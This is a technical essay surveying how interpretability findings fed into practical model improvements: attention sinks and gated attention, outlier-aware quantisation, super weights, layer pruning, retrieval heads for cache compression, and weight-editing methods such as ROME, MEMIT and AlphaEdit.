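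Even gpt-oss-20b has first-token sinks in its middle layers. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) suggests this is because OpenAI's term has no value vector, unlike the extra key and value that Sun and colleagues used. The model may still need the first token to supply a constant.

### Gated attention

A more direct way to switch off a head is to multiply its output by a number close to zero. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested this idea at Alibaba's Qwen team and several universities:

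gated output = σ(*Wx*) ⊙ head output

Here *x* is the vector at the current position, *W* is an additional matrix of weights, and ⊙ again means multiplying entry by entry. They compared 30 variants, which differed in where the gate sits, whether heads share it, and whether it has one value per head or one per entry of the output. Most comparisons used a model with 15 billion parameters, 2.5 billion of them active for each token, trained on 400 billion tokens. Because a gate adds parameters, they also trained models that used extra parameters in other ways.

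| Change to attention | Added parameters | Perplexity | Attention on first token | Typical largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.026 | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| 16 more query heads | 201 million | 5.953 | – | – |
| Output gate, one value per entry | 201 million | 5.761 | 4.8% | 94 |
| Output gate, one value per head | 1.6 million | 5.792 | 7.3% | 98 |
| Gate on the values instead | 25 million | 5.820 | 29.7% | 125 |
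| Output gate restricted to 0.5–1 | 201 million | 5.900 | 45.1% | 892 |

The gate with one value per head achieves most of the gain while adding very few parameters, and it outperforms a model that adds over 100 times as many. Even the larger gate slows the model by less than 2%.

In the last two rows, gating improves perplexity without eliminating the sink, so removing sinks may not be the only reason gating helps. A gate that never goes below 0.5 can't switch a head off and leaves the sink almost as strong as before, yet it achieves nearly half of the best gate's improvement in perplexity. Gating the values achieves more than three quarters of that improvement and still leaves a substantial sink.

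Qiu and colleagues also attribute part of the gain to the nonlinearity that a gate adds. A head multiplies each token's vector by one matrix to get the values, then multiplies their weighted average by another matrix to get its final output. Without a nonlinear step in between, the two matrices are equivalent to a single, rather limited one. Putting a gate between them lets the head compute more. Normalising each head's weighted average, which is also nonlinear, lowered perplexity to 5.847 without a gate.

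The evidence that gating makes training more stable comes from models with 1.7 billion parameters. At a high learning rate, the ordinary 48-layer model diverged. The gated model trained normally at the same rate and reached a perplexity of 7.08, compared with 7.36 for the best ordinary model, which used a lower rate. In the longest run, on 3.5 trillion tokens, gating removed most of the sudden jumps in loss but improved perplexity by only 0.05. Qiu and colleagues think the gated model's smaller activations make training more stable by reducing rounding errors.

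Qiu and colleagues also compared a gated model with an ordinary one on long texts. Both scored just under 80 on a retrieval benchmark at 32,000 tokens, the longest texts they had trained on. Qiu and colleagues then used a standard technique to extend the models' range to 128,000 tokens without further training. At that length, the gated model scored 59 and the ordinary one 32. A possible reason is that the technique disturbs the match scores that sinks depend on, while a gate doesn't use those scores. But Qiu and colleagues offer no rigorous explanation, and the models were small.

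The gate and the learned sink are closely related mathematically. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that adding exp(*b*) to the denominator is the same as multiplying ordinary attention by σ(*L* − *b*), where *L* now covers all the tokens. So the heads in gpt-oss have gates too, but these depend only on how well the keys match the query. The Qwen gate has its own weights and can depend on anything in the current token's vector.

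Alibaba added the gate to Qwen3-Next in September 2025, four months after Qiu and colleagues' paper came out. Alibaba Cloud said it did this because the gate removes attention sinks and massive activations, which improves numerical stability. According to Sebastian Raschka's *Gated attention*, the model has 48 layers and repeats a pattern of three delta-rule layers followed by one gated attention layer. Qwen3.5, with 397 billion parameters, uses the same pattern, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) traces its gate to Qiu and colleagues' paper. gpt-oss and MiMo-V2-Flash use the learned sink instead. The gate and the learned sink both have to be added before training, so they benefit only new models.

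### How much came from looking inside

The analysis of sinks clearly came before the learned sink in gpt-oss, and OpenAI refers to it. But the component is older than that analysis. PyTorch, the standard software for building neural networks, has had options since 2019 for adding an all-zero key and value, or a learned pair, to an attention layer. Few language models used these options, but the research on sinks gave developers a reason to.

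In June 2023 Yelysei Bondarenko and colleagues at Qualcomm noticed that outliers came from attention heads that were learning to do nothing, and they proposed an output gate based on what they saw inside the models. Qiu and colleagues started instead from the observation that many kinds of gates improved networks but nobody had isolated their effect. They found the best position for the gate by testing alternatives, and measurements of attention sinks helped explain why that position worked best. Gates were already so common that someone would probably have found this one by trial and error before long.

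### Does this count as interpretability?

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts, a linguist and AI researcher at Stanford, disputes the complaint that the field hasn't improved models. He lists Zeiler and Fergus's image filters and H3 as successes, then points to years of study of outlier values and attention sinks. He writes that this work may be ad hoc and rely on intuition, "but it is still interpretability work". He thinks a sceptic who places the step of improving a model outside interpretability defines the field too narrowly.

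Potts is right that whether work counts as interpretability shouldn't depend on how formal the method is. But he also writes that all major innovations derive from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave, which makes the category too broad to be useful. Every engineer who watches a loss curve is analysing how a network learns, and if that counts as interpretability, the claim that interpretability accelerates research becomes true by definition.

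At the other extreme, one could count only circuit-level work. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* gives a circuit-level account of sinks in a model with 124 million parameters. It shows that removing one learned term from the model's queries drastically weakens the sink. The paper appeared in April 2026, after all four of the released models had been trained, so it can't have influenced them.

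A reasonable middle position is to require an explanation of the model's behaviour in terms of its internals, and an experiment that could have proved the explanation wrong. Xiao and colleagues' experiment with line breaks meets this standard, as does Sun and colleagues' experiment replacing massive activations with their averages. The standard also fits how some specialists describe their field. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering, but includes simply looking for unusually large activations and weights among the field's methods.

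StreamingLLM, the learned sink and the output gate all count as interpretability successes by Potts's definition, and all are in widely available software or models. By the middle definition, StreamingLLM and the learned sink count fully and the gate counts partly. If only circuits count, none of the three qualifies, and the clearest success so far is H3, which no leading language model uses. So far, the closer research comes to full reverse engineering, the less of it has reached production models.

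## Pruning, quantisation and memory savings

Compression reduces the memory or computation a model needs while keeping most of its performance. Unlike gates and learned sinks, it also works on models that have already been trained. Quantisation stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, pruning deletes weights or whole layers, and cache compression keeps less information about the earlier text. Engineers must work out what the model can do without, so an explanation of its internals ought to help. How much it helps depends on how well compression works without such an explanation.

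### How one outlier ruins 8-bit rounding

Most models use 16 bits for each number. Using 8 bits halves the memory but leaves only 256 possible values. A common method, absmax quantisation, scales a list of numbers so that the largest becomes 127, and rounds the results to whole numbers:

stored integer = round(127·*x* ÷ largest |*x*| in the list)

The software reverses the scaling to recover approximate values. The table shows what happens to four activations with and without an outlier of 60 in the same list.

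| Original | Stored, no outlier | Recovered | Stored, with outlier | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 21 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −53 | −0.50 | −1 | −0.47 |
| 0.9 | 95 | 0.90 | 2 | 0.94 |
| 1.2 | 127 | 1.20 | 3 | 1.42 |

The outlier stretches the scale so much that neighbouring integers stand for values 0.47 apart. With a massive activation of 2,600 in the list, everything smaller than about 10 would be rounded to zero.

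*LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) examines where such outliers occur. A model with 6.7 billion parameters produces about 150,000 of them in a text of 2,048 tokens, but they all fall in the same six entries of the activation vector. As models grow from 6 to 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outliers rises from 65% to 100%, and ordinary 8-bit rounding begins to fail. The outliers also matter to the model's performance, since setting those few entries to zero raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000%, compared with 0.1% for seven random entries.

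Dettmers and colleagues therefore multiply the outlier entries in 16 bits and the other 99.9% in 8 bits, and add the results. Their method, LLM.int8(), also gives each row of activations and each column of weights its own scale. The table compares its perplexity with that of methods that treat all entries alike.

| Method | 2.7 billion parameters | 6.7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 14.43 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
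| One scale per matrix | 15.11 | 14.59 | 19.08 |
| One scale per row and column | 14.98 | 14.13 | 16.48 |
| The same, with the range shifted to fit the data | 14.36 | 13.38 | 13.47 |
| LLM.int8() | 14.44 | 13.24 | 12.45 |

With the crudest rounding, the 13-billion-parameter model predicts text worse than an uncompressed model a tenth its size. Nearly all of LLM.int8()'s advantage comes from handling the outliers separately. Adding this step alone to a simpler method that uses one scale per row cut perplexity from 16.49 to 12.46.

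The method reduced the memory needed for BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, by a factor of 1.96, which let it fit on a server with eight consumer graphics cards. BLOOM ran at about the same speed, but the method's extra steps can slow down models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters.

*SmoothQuant* (2022) uses the same finding but keeps everything in 8 bits. It divides the activations in an outlier entry by a constant and multiplies the matching weights by the same constant, which leaves their product unchanged. Llama-2-7B's perplexity rose only from 5.47 to 5.52.

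Engineers can also limit the damage without knowing where the outliers are. Two other methods from 2022, ZeroQuant and nuQmm, give each small group of numbers its own scale, so an outlier affects only its own group. ZeroQuant compressed a 20-billion-parameter model to 8 bits with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI's gpt-oss models store most of their weights in a 4-bit format with one scale for every 32 numbers. Newer chips also support 8-bit floating-point numbers, which stay fairly accurate for small values next to large ones, so plain rounding loses almost no accuracy. *Is (Selective) Round-To-Nearest Quantization All You Need?* (2025) points out that papers on advanced methods often dismiss plain rounding or claim to beat it.

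### Super weights

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that a model can depend on a single weight, which they called a super weight. They showed that it produces the massive activation described in the previous section. In Llama-7B, it is in an early layer, in the second matrix of the part that processes each position separately. The table shows the effect of setting weights to zero.

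| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tasks | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Without 7,000 other very large weights | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Without the super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Without it, but with the massive activation restored | 50.1% | 721 |

Restoring the activation recovered only about 40% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must do something else too. Removing it also shifted the model's predictions towards common words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81%. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9%.

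Finding a super weight takes a single prompt. Each output of the matrix is a sum of inputs, each multiplied by a weight. If input *k* and output *j* are both enormous, the product from input *k* must dominate the sum, and the weight connecting *k* to *j* is the super weight. Most models that Yu and colleagues examined had three or fewer, and none had more than six.

For 8-bit compression, they set the one massive activation aside, rounded the others and then put it back. Perplexity for Llama-7B was 5.68 in 16 bits, 5.83 with plain 8-bit rounding, 5.74 with their method and 5.71 with SmoothQuant. Their method is simpler than SmoothQuant and needs no sample data, but plain rounding had raised perplexity by only 0.15. On Mistral-7B, their method lowered perplexity by only 0.01.

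Existing methods had also been protecting super weights before anyone knew about them. AWQ, which searches for the best scaling of each group of weights, multiplied the super weight in Llama-7B by 12 before rounding. SqueezeLLM keeps the most extreme 0.05% of weights in 16 bits, and these always included the super weights.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the removal experiment in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. When they removed super weights located through activations, five models collapsed. In OLMo-7B, for example, perplexity rose from 9.6 to 42,024. In five other models, removing the largest weights instead had no measurable effect. Finding the weights that matter therefore requires examining the activations as well as the weights.

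They also tried training only the supposedly important weights. OLMo-1B's score on a science quiz fell from 61% to about 25%, the level of random guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same layers instead raised the score from 61% to 64%. A weight that is essential to the finished model can thus be a poor choice for training.

Later compression research has built on super weights. *Float8@2bits* (2026) uses the method for detecting them to decide which layers to compress less, but needs it only for some Llama and Qwen models. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* extends the idea to models that send each token through a few of many small networks, called experts. It identifies a very small set of experts that engineers shouldn't prune.

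### Removing weights and layers

The outlier finding also led to a better rule for pruning. The simplest rule deletes the weights closest to zero, but a small weight can matter a lot if it multiplies an outlier activation. In *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, Sun and colleagues therefore score each weight by its size times the size of the activations it multiplies, and delete the lowest-scoring weights for each output. Their method, Wanda, did much better than the simplest rule and about as well as a recent method that recalculates the remaining weights. But deleting scattered weights saves little time on ordinary chips, so removing whole layers is more attractive.

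In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) reasoned that if a block of layers barely changes the running total that passes through a transformer, the model should work without those layers. Interpretability research had already suggested that many layers might change the total very little. The logit lens, a method from 2020, converts the running total after each layer into a token prediction, and these predictions often change only gradually from layer to layer.

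They measured the change across a block of *n* layers by the angle between the vector *x* that enters it and the vector *y* that leaves it:

distance = arccos(*x*·*y* ÷ (‖*x*‖‖*y*‖)) ÷ π

They averaged this distance over many texts, removed the block with the smallest distance, and briefly trained the remaining model to repair the damage. Llama-2 models kept most of their score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, until 45 to 55% of their layers were removed, when their scores fell abruptly to the level of random guessing. The drop came at 35% for Mistral-7B and 20% for the Qwen models. Removing half of a model's layers roughly halves both its memory and its computation.

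But the distances turned out to matter little. Gromov and colleagues also tried removing the deepest layers except the last, which requires no measurement on the model being pruned. This did badly without the repair training, but with it the results were nearly as good as when they chose layers by distance. They got the idea from looking at the distances, but anyone could have tried it without measuring them.

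Llama-2-70B got worse at school mathematics and common-sense reasoning as soon as they removed any layers, a serious loss that the exam score didn't show. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in models that reason at length before answering. Removing 10% of the layers from Qwen3-8B reduced its score on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, almost to zero, while its MMLU score declined only gradually. The pruned models often got stuck in loops, rechecking the same step. Training on 10,000 worked solutions helped but didn't restore the original ability.

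Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, removed one layer at a time to find out why pruning harms generative reasoning. They gave the models arithmetic problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of the answer, so errors couldn't come from a failure in a long chain of reasoning. Removing certain middle layers from Llama-3.1-8B still caused many errors. In Qwen, removing one particular layer led to unbalanced brackets in code. These layers apparently do specific computations that a multiple-choice exam hardly requires.

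Retraining repaired only part of the damage. Shrestha and colleagues trained a pruned Llama on school mathematics, and it reached 51.5%, against 79.3% for the intact model. They also tested a version of Llama that Nvidia had cut to half its layers and then retrained on 94 billion tokens, and it kept only about half of the original score. Pruned models like these would make poor research agents, which have to write code and reason through long problems. Here, interpretability did more to explain why pruning fails than to improve it.

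### Retrieval heads and the key-value cache

The key-value cache is the store of earlier tokens' keys and values that StreamingLLM keeps small. In Llama-3-8B, each of 32 layers stores 8 keys and 8 values per token, and each of these consists of 128 numbers of 2 bytes:

32 × (8 + 8) × 128 × 2 = 65,536 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token

For 2²⁰ tokens, or about a million, that is 137 gigabytes. The model's weights take up only 16 gigabytes.

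Much of this memory turns out to be unnecessary because few heads look far back. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, took their inspiration partly from induction heads. They hid a sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and asked the model a question that only the needle answers. For each token of the answer, they checked whether a head put its largest attention weight on that same token in the needle:

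retrieval score = number of needle tokens the head copies ÷ number of tokens in the needle

They ran about 600 such tests on each model. Only 3 to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, and 45 to 73% scored exactly zero. When they switched off the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50% at finding the needle. Switching off random heads did far less damage. Without its retrieval heads, a model still writes fluently, but it makes up the answer. It also gets worse at step-by-step reasoning, which requires looking back at the question.

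Wu and colleagues suggested that cache compression should take these heads into account. Guangxuan Xiao, a co-author who had earlier led the work on StreamingLLM, then did this with another group. *DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the full cache for retrieval heads and only the attention sinks and recent tokens for all other heads.

To decide which heads need the full cache, they gave each one a number α between 0 and 1 and mixed two versions of its output:

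output = α·(attention to all tokens) + (1 − α)·(attention to sinks and recent tokens)

In models where several heads share keys and values, the whole group gets one α. They hid ten random 32-word passkeys in long texts and trained only the α values. The training penalised large values of α and changes in the model's final activations on the passkeys, so a head keeps a high α only if it needs the distant tokens. The training takes a few hours on eight graphics chips. Heads with an α above some threshold then get the full cache.

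| | Each head has its own keys and values | Heads share keys and values |
|---|---|---|
| Share of heads with a full cache in the needle test | 25% | 50% |
| Reduction in memory | up to 2.55-fold | up to 1.67-fold |
| Speed-up when generating text | up to 2.18-fold | up to 1.50-fold |
| Speed-up when reading the prompt | up to 1.73-fold | up to 1.63-fold |

With these shares, accuracy on the needle test was comparable to accuracy with a full cache. On a broader set of long-text tasks, DuoAttention lost less accuracy than StreamingLLM and three other methods that discard tokens, at the same cache size.

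The method doesn't use the retrieval score. Xiao and colleagues argue that attention weights alone can miss heads that matter, and that measuring the change in output allows more compression. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) notes that the score counts only literal copying, so it may miss heads that help the model paraphrase or reason. The idea that a minority of heads need the whole text came from interpretability, but the method finds those heads by ordinary optimisation.

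Simpler changes save as much memory or more, but developers have to make them before or during training. Sharing keys and values among groups of four heads, as Llama-3-8B does, cuts the cache to a quarter of its size and requires no knowledge of what any head does. DuoAttention saves less on models that already share keys and values this way, as the table shows. The short attention windows in Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash save even more than sharing does. DuoAttention is most useful for models already trained without such savings.

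### Would compression have improved anyway?

In two of these cases, findings about model internals clearly came before the efficiency method. Dettmers and colleagues write that their analysis of outliers was critical to the design of LLM.int8(). Wu and colleagues described retrieval heads six months before DuoAttention and proposed the application it used. The evidence that internal findings mattered is weaker for layer pruning, because a crude rule worked nearly as well as the internal measurement.

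LLM.int8() was also widely available from the start, through Hugging Face's Transformers library. The developers of GLM-130B, a large Chinese open model, used LLM.int8()'s findings to compress it to 8 bits without loss. There is no public evidence that any leading model uses DuoAttention or special handling for super weights, though companies seldom disclose such details.

Most of the savings would probably have come without interpretability research. ZeroQuant achieved lossless 8-bit compression in the same year as LLM.int8() by quantising in smaller groups, though on a much smaller model. AWQ and SqueezeLLM protected super weights before Yu and colleagues identified them. The outlier research showed many engineers clearly what they had to fix, and may have saved them a year of trial and error. DuoAttention would have been harder to arrive at without interpretability, because before retrieval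 heads were discovered there was less reason to expect that a model could work without most of its cache.

An AI system may have been able to come up with even that idea. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained to propose research. One of its proposals, "Long-Context Retrieval Heads", suggested finding the heads and removing them to test their effect. The proposal scored 9 out of 10 for its hypothesis and 7 for its method when compared with the published work. This is a single favourable example, and the model didn't run the experiments or compress anything.

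Zhang and colleagues list efficiency as one of three main uses of mechanistic interpretability, alongside alignment and capability. But the compression methods above rely on individual weights, layers, experts and heads, rather than complete circuits or the features of a sparse autoencoder. The speed-ups that Anthropic's models achieved on small training programs came from rewriting code, which doesn't require explaining the trained model.

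### How cheaper inference buys more research agents

If the cost of inference (running a trained model) halves, a laboratory with a fixed budget can run twice as many agents at once for the same number of hours to read papers, write code and analyse results.

Memory is often the limit, because each agent needs its own cache. Suppose a chip has 80 gigabytes of memory and runs copies of Llama-3-8B that each work with 100,000 tokens of code and notes. The copies share one set of weights. Leaving out working memory, the numbers are:

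| Compression | Weights | Cache per agent | Agents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 GB | 13.1 GB | 4 |
| 8-bit weights | 8 GB | 13.1 GB | 5 |
| 8-bit weights, half the heads with a full cache | 8 GB | 6.6 GB | 10 |
| The same, with the cache in 4 bits | 8 GB | 1.6 GB | 43 |

Using retrieval heads doubles the number of agents, but storing the cache in 4 bits then quadruples it. Xiao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they combined DuoAttention with 8-bit weights and a 4-bit cache. This let a single A100 chip handle 3.3 million tokens with Llama-3-8B, 6.4 times as many as without compression, and much of that gain came from the lower precision. All 43 agents would share one chip's computing power, so each would run more slowly than one of the original four.

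Savings like these help only if the compressed model can still do the task. Suppose removing a quarter of a model's layers cuts its running cost by a quarter, but its success rate falls as much as the pruned Llama's did on school mathematics, from 79.3% to 51.5%. Each solved problem would then cost about 15% more, because the cost per success (cost per attempt divided by success rate) would rise from 1 ÷ 0.793 = 1.26 to 0.75 ÷ 0.515 = 1.46.

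## Editing trained models and correcting their training

Model editing changes a chosen fact or behaviour by altering some of a trained model's weights, without retraining it. It is the most direct way an explanation of a model's internals could be used to improve the model. If editing worked well enough, an AI system with access to its own weights could correct its mistakes in seconds. Most research on editing deals with single facts, because it is easy to check whether a model has learned one.

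### How causal tracing locates a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, stores facts such as the location of Seattle's Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt like "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers record all its activations. In the second they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less likely. In the third they keep the noise but restore one vector, at one token and one layer, to its value from the first run:

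effect = P("Seattle") with noise and one vector restored − P("Seattle") with noise

A large effect means that the restored vector carries information the model needs to recall the fact.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the output of the layers' feed-forward part, which processes each position separately, recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention at the same token. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward parts in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject once the model has processed the subject's full name, and that attention later moves the fact to the end of the sentence.

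### The ROME update

To test this idea, they tried to rewrite facts at that location. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second matrix of the feed-forward part, *W*, as a memory. The neuron activations at the subject's last token serve as a key *k*, and the memory returns the value *Wk*. (These keys and values are separate from the ones in attention.) ROME changes the matrix so that it returns a new value *v* for this key:

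*Ŵ* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ, Λ = (*v* − *Wk*) ÷ ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

- *k* is the subject's key, averaged over several short texts that end with the subject's name.
- *v* is a value that makes the model give the new answer. A short optimisation finds it without changing any weights.
- *v* − *Wk* is the difference between the value the memory should return and the one it returns now.
- *C* is the sum of *kkᵀ* over many other keys, estimated from Wikipedia text. It shows which entries of the key other subjects use heavily, and multiplying by *C*⁻¹ shifts the change towards entries they seldom use.

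If *C* is the identity matrix and the key has length one, this becomes the delta rule that Kimi Delta Attention uses to update its memory as it processes input.

Suppose that keys and values have two entries instead of thousands, and that the value (1, 0) means Seattle and (0, 1) means Paris. *W* has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), and the Space Needle's key is (1, 1), so the memory returns (1, 0), or Seattle. Other subjects use the first entry more, so *C* has the rows (4, 0) and (0, 1). Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes four steps:

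1. The difference *v* − *Wk* is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1).
2. *C*⁻¹*k* is (0.25, 1), and its product with *k* is 1.25, so Λ = (−0.8, 0.8).
3. The change to the matrix has the rows (−0.2, −0.8) and (0.2, 0.8).
4. The new matrix has the rows (0.8, −0.8) and (0.2, 0.8), and returns (0, 1) for the Space Needle.

Another Seattle landmark with the key (1, 0) used to return (1, 0) and now returns (0.8, 0.2), which is still mostly Seattle. Without *C*, it would return (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the two cities.

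Meng and colleagues tested single edits on 7,500 false statements. The table shows how often GPT-2 XL assigned a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one, and how often it still assigned a higher probability to the right answer for similar subjects whose answers should not have changed.

| | New answer | New answer when reworded | Similar subjects still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
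| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

A single edit is quite precise but works in only one direction. After the model learns that the Space Needle is in Paris, changing its answer about Seattle's best-known landmark takes a separate edit. Meng and colleagues intended ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts and did not propose it for large-scale updates.

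### From one edit to thousands

Much of the same group soon tried larger numbers. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT, which spreads each change over several layers and solves for many facts at once:

Δ = *R Kᵀ*(*C* + *K Kᵀ*)⁻¹

The columns of *K* are the keys of all the new facts, and the columns of *R* are the differences between the desired and current values. After MEMIT wrote 10,000 facts into GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the model gave the right answer for 96.7% of them. The figure was 69.6% with plain fine-tuning and 21.0% with ROME applied 10,000 times in a row, which also reduced accuracy on unrelated questions from 27% to under 1%.

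MEMIT's good result depends on having all the facts at the start, but in practice new facts arrive over time. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that repeatedly edited models slowly lose earlier edits and other knowledge, and may then break down abruptly. MEMIT lost about a third as many earlier edits as ROME, but models edited with it also deteriorated.

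Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, proposed to prevent such damage by construction. They multiply each change by a matrix *P* that turns every key they want to protect into zero. For a protected key *k₀*:

(*W* + Δ*P*)*k₀* = *Wk₀* + Δ*Pk₀* = *Wk₀*

The memory's output for that key stays the same, however large Δ is. After 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% with MEMIT.

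The guarantee would be exact only if the protected keys had no component in any direction that *P* uses. Such directions hardly exist in practice, so AlphaEdit also uses directions in which the keys' components are very small. *BetaEdit* (2026) measured the resulting errors on Llama-3-8B and found that they grew throughout a series of 2,000 edits and often exceeded MEMIT's.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the original result at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. At 5,000 edits, all four models they tested preferred the new answer only 48 to 49% of the time, which is roughly chance on a test that compares two answers. By 10,000 edits, Llama-3-8B's score on the MMLU exam had dropped from about 0.6 to near 0.1, while GPT-J had recovered almost completely. AlphaEdit also failed from the outset on Phi-3 and Gemma 2, possibly because these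 models arrange or rescale their layers differently. The edited models were already writing incoherent text after 2,000 edits, and Suresh and Hariharan could not say with certainty whether the edits or a fault in the published code caused it.

Newer methods allow more edits before collapse. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu et al., November 2026) links the collapse to growth in the edited weights. The upper limit on this growth rises in proportion to the number of edits *t* with ROME or MEMIT, and in proportion to 1 + ln *t* with AlphaEdit. The paper's method keeps a running sum of *kkᵀ* over all edits, which lets it reproduce the matrix that a single batch would have given, and its limit stays constant. After 10,000 edits, AlphaEdit's limit is about 10 times as high as this method's.

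With the new method, Qwen3-8B gave the new answer 91.3% of the time after 10,000 single edits. It also kept most of its general ability, with an MMLU score of 70.5%, only 2 points lower than after the first 1,000 edits. But it gave the new answer to reworded questions only 49.0% of the time, and the edits changed most of its answers to unrelated prompts, with just 8.8% staying the same. On a second set of facts, it gave the new answer to reworded questions 84.5% of the time.

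Other recent editing methods also remain stable over long series of edits. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *More Edits, More Stable* that several of these methods share a step that rescales the signal from each new fact using running statistics, and that they collapse immediately without it. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) reports another method that stayed stable through 10,000 edits on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. No leading developer is publicly known to update its models this way. It is usually easier to let a model look up recent facts and read them in its prompt.

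### Does locating a fact help to edit it?

On average, ROME's edits worked best in roughly the layers that causal tracing had pointed to, which suggested that knowing where a model stores a fact helps to change it. But when Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) looked at individual facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, they found almost no relationship between how strongly causal tracing pointed to a layer and how well editing that layer worked.

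They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one at various layers. Many facts appeared to be stored outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, but edits generally didn't work better where tracing had found the fact. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) in layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and near zero in most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer they tried except the last.

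Hase and colleagues also designed an editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible, in which the edit has to restore the right answer despite noise added to the subject. Tracing results predicted success on this task to some extent, but the choice of layer still mattered far more.

A plausible reason is that an edit can leave the old fact in place and add a stronger signal anywhere the information passes through, which later layers will use instead. Causal tracing may therefore correctly identify where the model recalls a fact and still be little use for choosing where to intervene. ROME draws more on the idea that a feed-forward matrix works as a memory than on causal tracing. Mor Geva and colleagues found evidence for this idea in transformers in 2021, and the mathematics of such memories dates from the 1970s.

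### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Researchers often compute the vector as the difference between the average activations on texts with a concept and on texts without it, or they take a feature from a sparse autoencoder.

The most thorough comparison with simpler methods is AxBench, which Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues at Stanford published in January 2025. They tried to make two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, include each of 500 concepts in their answers. A language model graded every answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a zero on any of them made the overall score zero.

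Asking for the concept in the prompt did best on AxBench, with an average score of about 0.9. Fine-tuning methods scored 0.6 to 0.7, and a steering vector trained for the purpose scored about 0.5. Directions computed from average activations scored little more than 0.2, and sparse autoencoder features less than 0.2. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues cite AxBench as a reason for the field to test its methods against ordinary alternatives, which many papers don't do.

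Part of the problem is choosing the right feature, because a feature can respond to a concept without causing the model to mention it. Dana Arad and colleagues showed later in 2025 that selecting features by their effect on the output makes steering two to three times as effective.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results from May, gives an example. When a Claude model answers "What is the color of grass?", two similar features for "green" are active. Suppressing the first changes the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second has no effect. The second feature mostly feeds into later features for colour codes in software. When the model is asked for the code for green, suppressing the second feature changes the answer to the code for blue.

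Anthropic then tested whether such connections help predict which feature will steer. It assembled 10 groups of three to five similar features, where only one feature in each group changed the model's answer. It had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the features in each group. The score is 0 if the right feature always comes first and 1 if it always comes last, so random guessing would average 0.5.

| What Claude saw about each feature | Average rank score |
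|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the output words it favours | 0.446 |
| Activating texts, plus the later features it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Claude did barely better than chance when given only the activating texts, which are the usual basis for naming features. The connections help, but ten groups is a very small sample, and even the best score is far from reliable.

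### Using internal signals in training

Developers can also use findings about model internals to change how they train a model. The result then becomes part of the weights, so nobody has to intervene each time the model runs.

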